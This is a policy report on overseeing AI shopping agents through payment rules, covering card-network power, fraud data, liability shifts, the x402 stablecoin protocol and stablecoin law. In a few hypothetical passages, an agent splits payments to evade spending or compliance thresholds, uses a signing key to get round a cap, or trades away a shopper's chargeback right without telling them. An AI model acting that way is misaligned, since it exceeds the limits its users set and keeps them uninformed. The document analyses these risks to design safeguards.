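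The EBA (2025) also reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require the check. But even authenticated payments had much higher fraud rates when the recipient was outside the EEA, so something besides authentication must matter, possibly weak cooperation between banks in different countries. The requirement probably reduced card fraud, but by far less than a factor of 17.

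Among bank transfers, by contrast, authenticated payments have more fraud than exempt ones. The exempt payments include poor targets for fraud, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts and payments through secure corporate systems. Criminals have also learned to persuade customers to complete the authentication check themselves. Manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of transfer fraud by value in 2024.

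Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers, compared with 38% for cards. The EBA and ECB suggest that some providers may treat every authenticated payment as one the customer authorised. The same could happen to an agent's user if a bank accepted the fingerprint they used to approve an instruction on Monday as proof that they had agreed to a purchase the agent made on Thursday.

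Under one exemption, a provider with a low fraud rate can skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €500 that it judges to be low-risk. About 29% of the remote card payments made without strong authentication in 2024 used this exemption. A network could similarly let agents from a provider with a good record make larger purchases without asking the user, and withdraw that permission if the record worsened.

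The figures are also a reason to be cautious about treating agents' purchases as merchant-initiated payments, the category for charges such as a gym's monthly fee. Fraud on merchant-initiated payments was between 0.12% and 0.15% of their value in 2024, compared with 0.033% for all card payments. The comparison is a little unfair because the overall figure includes payments in shops, which are safer.

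### Pornhub in 2020

Card networks can also change a merchant's behaviour by threatening to cut it off. On 4 December 2020, a New York Times column by Nicholas Kristof described videos of child sexual abuse and rape on Pornhub, a site where anyone could upload pornography. Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate. Four days later, Pornhub announced that only verified users could upload videos.

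On 10 December, Mastercard said it had found unlawful material on Pornhub and told the banks that connected the site to its network to stop accepting Mastercard cards there. Visa suspended payments while it investigated. Within days, Pornhub had taken down every video from an unverified user, which was most of its library. Journalists and campaigners had criticised the site for years without getting a change on that scale. The networks weren't the only pressure, though, because the column also brought the threat of lawsuits and new laws.

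The networks had a strong reason to act because the material they objected to was illegal. But the ban also stopped payments for lawful videos, and Pornhub complained that it hurt performers who had done nothing wrong. In 2021, Mastercard replaced case-by-case judgement with published requirements for adult sites, so sites could at least find out what they had to do. The requirements included checking the age and identity of everyone shown, reviewing material before publication and resolving complaints within seven business days.

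### Steam and itch.io in 2025

The games removed in 2025 raise a harder problem, because Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, says its policy was to sell games that were legal to distribute. On 11 July, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter to payment companies, according to WN Hub. Days later, Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content" and told developers to comply with the standards of payment processors and financial institutions, 404 Media reported in *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. Steam also removed some games.

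A smaller store, itch.io, went further and hid all its adult games from search results. Its statement, *Update on NSFW content* (2025), said its payment processors had begun to scrutinise the site after Collective Shout campaigned over the game *No Mercy*. The store had already banned that game in April.

The companies disagree about who was responsible. Mastercard said in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites, and that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". Valve replied the same day, in a statement published in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had spoken instead to processors and their acquiring banks. The processors then rejected Valve's policy, citing Mastercard's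 Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to its brand.

Both accounts could be literally true. Mastercard could have reminded acquirers of its rule without naming a game or demanding a removal, and the processors could then have demanded the removals themselves. Nobody outside these companies can know whether that happened without seeing the messages.

Mastercard's statement about lawful purchases is harder to defend. According to the summary in Spilled.gg's *Valve reveals payment processors used Mastercard rules to force Steam content restrictions*, the rule covers both illegal transactions and those that Mastercard decides may damage its reputation. A processor therefore can't safely assume that every lawful sale is acceptable.

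Calabresi's argument helps explain why the processors were so cautious. Suppose a processor earns $100 a year from sales of a lawful but controversial game, and sees a 1% chance of a $25,000 penalty from the network. The expected penalty is $250, so the processor drops the game, even though it would probably never have caused a problem. The harm from that decision falls on the developer and its customers. If a rule penalises a gatekeeper for allowing bad transactions but not for blocking good ones, the gatekeeper will tend to block too many.

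Itch.io's size also mattered. The store said it had "limited ability to 'push back'" compared with Steam and couldn't risk losing PayPal or Stripe, according to Otaku USA Magazine's *itch.io Shares Partial List of Themes Now Banned from Video Games*. 404 Media reported that it relisted free adult games about a week later, while its founder was still negotiating with processors over paid ones. It also began looking for other processors.

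### Who should decide which agents may trade?

These cases support a serious objection to overseeing agents through payments. A few private companies would decide which agents could take part in much of online commerce, and would profit from the decision. Suppose an agent pays by bank transfer whenever that is cheaper, which saves the shop money but costs Visa a fee. Visa could refuse to register the agent on security grounds, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether security was the real reason.

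Networks do need some power to exclude. If an agent is emptying its users' accounts, nobody should have to wait for a court before stopping its payments. A better reply to the objection is to limit this power in several ways than to remove it.

A network could publish its grounds for removing an agent and restrict them to matters such as fraud, broken spending limits and false records. Damage to the network's brand is too vague to include. Mastercard's requirements for adult sites show that a network can write detailed rules. However, publishing every fraud test would help criminals evade those tests.

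A provider appealing its removal needs reasons, a deadline, a reviewer outside the team that removed it, and access to whoever made the decision. Valve, for example, could argue only with processors, which had no power to change Mastercard's rule. During an appeal, a network could lower the agent's spending limit instead of cutting it off, unless users were in immediate danger.

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator can order the systems it regulates to give payment firms access, under the 2013 act that created it. Parliament wrote this power with banks and similar firms in mind, so it might not help an AI company without a payments licence. Public supervision is also risky, because a government could press a network to exclude agents that the government dislikes.

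The US Department of Justice sued Visa under competition law in September 2024, alleging that the company had illegally kept competitors out of debit payments. Such cases take years, too long for a small provider that can't accept payments in the meantime.

The move to chip cards is a more encouraging example. Hayashi and colleagues describe how Visa and Mastercard held rights to the chip technology and could have used them to favour themselves over smaller American debit networks. Federal rules required every debit card to work with at least two unaffiliated networks. After a long dispute, Visa and Mastercard began agreeing in 2014 to license the technology to the smaller networks for free. Agent tokens could create the same problem if they work with only one network. A similar rule could require every registered agent to support at least two unaffiliated ways to pay.

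### What carries over to agents

The chip rule was easy to apply because a shop either had a working chip terminal or didn't. A network could use the same approach to get shops and agent providers to support signed mandates. If a purchase broke the user's limit, the loss could fall on whichever company had failed to send or check the mandate. Good judgement is much harder to reward this way, because no piece of equipment shows that an agent can tell a road shoe from a trail shoe. A provider could install everything the network asked for and still sell an agent that makes careless purchases.

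Replacing card terminals across the United States took years, but an agent provider can update its software for all its users in a day. The right incentive might therefore work faster for agents than it did for chip cards, at least for mistakes the provider knows how to fix. However, the chip rule moved losses between issuers and merchants, who already settled money through the network, whereas agent providers don't.

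The movement of fraud is mainly a warning about how criminals respond to rules. If networks made registered agents safer, thieves would probably turn to unregistered ones and to shops that accept orders through ordinary web forms. Honest mistakes don't move in this way, because an agent that misreads a discount isn't choosing shops for their weak security. So a rule that reduced such mistakes could have a more lasting effect than one aimed at fraud, unless providers avoided it by leaving the register.

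Measuring that effect requires figures from before the rule. The American studies could compare the years before and after the 2015 deadline because researchers had already collected data on fraud and chargebacks. The European report has complete data only from 2022, two years after its rule took effect. If a network introduced a liability shift for agents now, before banks have a common way to mark agents' payments, nobody could reliably tell whether it had worked.

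## Which protections remain when an agent pays in stablecoins?

A liability shift affects only payments on the network that adopts it, and an agent can pay in stablecoins instead of using a card or a bank account. The U.S. Congress's *GENIUS Act* (2025) defines a payment stablecoin as a digital token, designed for payments, that its issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of money. One of the best known is USDC, which Circle issues and redeems for a dollar per coin. Stablecoins move on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone with a wallet's private key can send the coins in it.

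### How an agent pays five cents

Many agents that pay in stablecoins use a protocol called x402, which began at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and now belongs to an industry foundation. Its name comes from code 402, which web servers can send to mean "Payment Required", just as they send 404 for a missing page. Engineers reserved code 402 in the 1990s for a kind of online payment that never caught on.

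Suppose the shopper's agent wants to see a shoe's price history before deciding whether $120 is a good price, and a data service charges five cents per lookup. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe the steps:

1. The agent requests the page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: five cents in USDC, the blockchain to use, the seller's wallet address and a time limit.
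3. The agent's wallet signs a permission to transfer that amount to that address. The permission has an expiry time and a nonce, so nobody can use it twice. The agent repeats its request with the permission attached.
4. The server passes the permission to a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain for the seller. The facilitator checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount and the expiry time.
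5. The server prepares the price history.
6. The facilitator submits the permission to the blockchain, which moves the coins, usually in about a second.
7. The server sends the page and a reference for the payment.

The seller can't raise the price after the buyer signs, because changing the amount would invalidate the signature. Under another option in x402's *Payment Schemes*, the buyer signs a maximum amount and the seller charges for actual use, so the buyer has to trust the seller's count of that use.

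Card fees make sales of a few cents impractical. Stripe's standard American rate, cited in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), is 2.9% plus 30 cents, so a seller would pay about 30 cents in fees on a five-cent sale. Coinbase's facilitator charges a tenth of a cent per payment after the first 1,000 each month. For payments smaller than a tenth of a cent, Circle collects many signed permissions and settles them together.

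A seller could reduce card fees per lookup by selling $50 of credit at once, paying $1.75 in fees for 1,000 lookups. But the user would then need an account with every service the agent might try. With x402, the agent needs only a funded wallet, according to Cloudflare, so it can pay a service the first time it finds one.

The total value of these payments is still small. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that x402 handled $15.0 million across 109.6 million payments between May 2025 and 21 April 2026, less than the agent orders Stripe recorded over one Black Friday weekend. The average payment was about 14 cents. The figures leave out traffic that the analytics firm Artemis identified as tests or wash trading, in which people pay themselves to make a service look busy.

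That adjustment makes a large difference. Artemis, which doesn't publish its full method, classed about 64% of x402 transactions between November 2025 and February 2026 as artificial, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*. About 4,000 wallets account for roughly 90% of the spending in the remaining payments, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

### Compared with a card

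| | Card payment by a registered agent | Basic x402 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The issuer knows the cardholder, and the network knows the agent provider | The seller sees a wallet address |
| Limits | The issuer and network can enforce them | The wallet's balance, plus any limits the buyer adds |
| Reversal | Chargeback | None, though the seller can send a refund |
| Loss | Law and network rules divide it | The wallet's owner bears it unless someone agrees to pay or loses in court |
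| Monitoring | The issuer and network see the shop's name and category | Anyone can see the addresses, amount and time |

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains why identity differs so much. In traditional finance, software can trade only after someone has opened an account and passed identity checks, but on a blockchain, software can control an address directly. Gong doesn't consider this safer. A company that hosts wallets may know who its customers are, but someone who creates a wallet at home doesn't have to tell anyone.

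The wallet's balance still protects the user by limiting losses. Wang and colleagues point out that x402 has no issuer extending credit, so an agent with $20 of coins can lose at most $20, as long as nothing refills the wallet automatically. The blocked balance in India's Reserve Pay works in much the same way.

Coinbase's guide says that there are no chargebacks once the coins have moved and that buyers must be careful whom they pay. It also warns that a buyer can pay twice if a payment is slow to confirm and the agent signs another. The buyer keeps any legal rights against the seller, such as the British right to cancel an online purchase, but a seller known only by its wallet address would be hard to pursue.

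The public ledger gives outsiders data that only Visa or a bank would have about card payments. If 20,000 wallets suddenly paid one address, any researcher could notice. But the ledger doesn't record who owns the wallets or what they bought. An x402 payment in USDC also looks the same as other transfers made with the same kind of signed permission, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), so a regulator couldn't identify agents' payments from the ledger alone.

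### Safeguards the buyer can add

Some of these protections are missing only from the basic version of x402. *x402 Specification v2* leaves budgets to whoever writes the buyer's software, but Coinbase's version can cap each payment, cap total spending over a period and restrict the agent to named sellers. If the software can't determine whether a payment went through, it counts the money as spent. These controls exist for only one programming language, and a developer has to set them.

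A spending cap in the agent's payment software doesn't limit an agent that gets hold of the signing key and uses other software. A smart-contract wallet is safer because it is a program on the blockchain that can reject any payment that breaks the owner's rules. An agent with a spending key then can't exceed the cap unless that key also lets it change the rules.

Buyers can also use escrow, which holds the money until someone releases it. *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026) proposed an escrow option for x402 in March 2026, and the foundation added it to the specifications in May. Suppose an agent orders a $20 market report. In the process described in *Scheme*, the coins go into escrow, the seller delivers the report, and a party called the capture authorizer either pays the seller or returns the money. If nobody acts before a deadline, the buyer can take the coins back.

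Escrow helps only if the capture authorizer examines the report. A facilitator that released the money whenever the server sent a file would pay even for a blank one. The authorizer can also order a refund after the seller has been paid, but Base's *Accept Payments* indicates that someone then has to supply the coins. For most services, Coinbase's guide recommends the ordinary fixed-price option, which has no refund mechanism. Under the rival Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe helped to build, a seller that wants to give a refund sends the money back separately, according to MPP's *Refunds*.

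An optional x402 extension lets the seller sign its offer and a receipt, which the buyer could use as evidence in a dispute. Coinbase's software doesn't enable the extension by default, and x402 has no equivalent of a card network to hear the dispute.

### Payment and delivery

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, divide each payment into four stages:

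- **Discovery:** the agent finds a service and its price.
- **Authorisation:** the system checks the payment against the rules the owner set.
- **Execution:** the coins move, and the software carries on with the task.
- **Accounting:** records connect the payment to the request and the result.

A mistake at one stage can go undetected at all the others. If the agent finds a fake data service, the payment may still fit the owner's rules, settle correctly and be recorded accurately. Coinbase's directory lists any paid service that has received a payment through Coinbase's facilitator, and the company tells users not to treat a listing as an endorsement.

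Zhang and colleagues' most important finding is that these systems connect payment to delivery only weakly. If the service takes five cents and returns an empty page, the ledger still records a successful payment. Any evidence about the page is in separate logs, which the seller may control. The survey describes a research design called A402, in which the payment becomes final only when the seller releases a secret that depends on doing the work. That could stop a seller from taking the money and doing nothing, but the buyer would still need another way to check whether the price history was accurate.

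An agent could get around spending rules that apply to each payment separately by splitting a large purchase into small ones. The survey also attributes this weakness to spending rules in general, which is too broad because, as it notes, some wallets can cap total spending. The criticism is stronger when several agents with separate wallets divide the payments among them.

### Compliance checks inside the transfer

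A blockchain program can also check a payment against legal rules before moving the money. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) demonstrates this with published code. See and Tan work for two Singaporean government agencies but wrote in a personal capacity.

In this system, the buyer's agent signs a payment and a second agent submits it to the checking program. The program tests the payment against rules on sanctions and on where the money came from, then returns "pass", "fail" or "pending". In the first of two scenarios, the payment passes and settles immediately.

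In the second, the payment is large enough that the buyer must show the source of the money, so the program holds the payment. The compliance agent proposes splitting it. One part meets the existing conditions and settles, while the rest stays in escrow until the buyer provides the evidence. The escrow is essential because an agent that split a payment and sent both parts at once would be evading the threshold.

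See and Tan show that the parts can work together, but they report no measurements of speed, cost or errors. Their checks cover financial crime, so they wouldn't catch an agent that bought the wrong report. A similar program could enforce a user's price limit, but a payer could presumably avoid it by sending ordinary coins directly, unless the issuer had built the check into the coin.

### What the law asks of issuers

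The GENIUS Act became law on 18 July 2025. In it, U.S. Congress requires approved issuers to:

- hold at least a dollar of safe reserves, such as bank deposits and short-term government debt, for every dollar of coins;
- publish their redemption procedures and, each month, what their reserves contain;
- follow the laws on money laundering and sanctions, which include verifying their own account holders;
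- be able to freeze coins, and obey lawful orders to do so.

The GENIUS Act takes effect 18 months after becoming law or 120 days after regulators issue final rules, whichever is earlier, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-3* (2026). The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the OCC was still aiming to finish its rules by November. Rules issued in November would be too late to bring the date forward, so the Act should take effect on 18 January 2027.

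These duties protect the value of coins people hold, not money an agent has spent. If the agent sends 120 USDC to a fake shop, the fraudster gets the right to redeem them for $120. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) describes rules on reserves, supervision and bankruptcy, but no right for payers to dispute a purchase. Other law might provide one. In January 2025, the CFPB proposed applying Regulation E to some stablecoin accounts, but withdrew the proposal that May.

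An issuer's power to freeze stablecoins could help after a large theft. A court or federal agency must first issue an order that identifies the coins or accounts, and the issuer can then block transfers. Investigators might well seek an order if a fake shop had taken $900,000 from 20,000 agents, but nobody is likely to seek one over a single $120 purchase. The thief could also swap the coins for another token before the issuer freezes them.

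The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation also focuses on issuers. A company that issues a coin tied to a single currency must be a bank or a licensed electronic money institution, and must redeem the coin at face value whenever the holder asks. A different set of laws requires the user's payment company to refund payments the user never consented to. In 2025, the European Banking Authority advised national regulators to treat some companies that transfer these coins for customers as payment companies. A user who holds the key to their own wallet has no such company to ask for a refund.

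### Could an agent simply switch rails?

One objection to overseeing agents through payment network rules is that a network's rules cover only payments made on that network. If Visa removed a provider whose agents kept breaking their limits, the provider could give its users stablecoin wallets and keep operating.

Payments could also move to stablecoins without anyone trying to avoid oversight. A shop that pays $3 in card fees on a $120 pair of shoes might offer them for $118 in USDC. An agent told to find the lowest price would save the shopper $2 and give up the right to a chargeback, perhaps without telling the shopper. If card networks made shops pay for agents' mistakes, shops would have even more reason to offer the discount.

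One reply is that an agent can spend stablecoins only where sellers accept them. Visa expects cards to suit consumer purchases and stablecoins to suit tiny payments between programs. Visa has an interest in that outcome, but shops do already take cards. The reply is much weaker for data, computing power and other online services, which x402 was designed to sell and which a harmful agent may want more than consumer goods.

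Another possible protection is the identity check sellers may face when they convert stablecoins into the ordinary money they eventually need for rent and wages. Coinbase treats withdrawal to a bank as a separate step, and an exchange or bank normally identifies the customer before paying out. This can help investigators find a fraudster, but the check comes after the payment, and it doesn't help when an honest seller delivers what a careless agent ordered. Agents that both earn and spend stablecoins may rarely need to convert them.

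Regulating issuers covers more payments, because an issuer can freeze its coins no matter which facilitator handles them. From July 2028, exchanges and similar companies generally won't be able to sell coins from unapproved issuers in the United States. They may offer a foreign issuer's coins only if the issuer can and will obey lawful orders. But the Act's restrictions on who may issue and sell coins don't apply to transactions through a person's own wallet, and x402 works with many tokens besides USDC. An issuer also can't enforce a shopper's $150 limit, because it never sees that limit.

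These replies are more convincing for organised crime than for ordinary mistakes. For mistakes, a rule in the wallet would be more useful, such as one that requires the user's approval for any irreversible payment above $10. The agent provider is often the company best placed to build in such a rule, but the GENIUS Act may not regulate it. The Act's category of "digital asset service provider" includes companies that hold or transfer coins for customers, but not those that only develop software for people who hold their own coins. A provider could therefore stay outside the category by leaving the key with the user.
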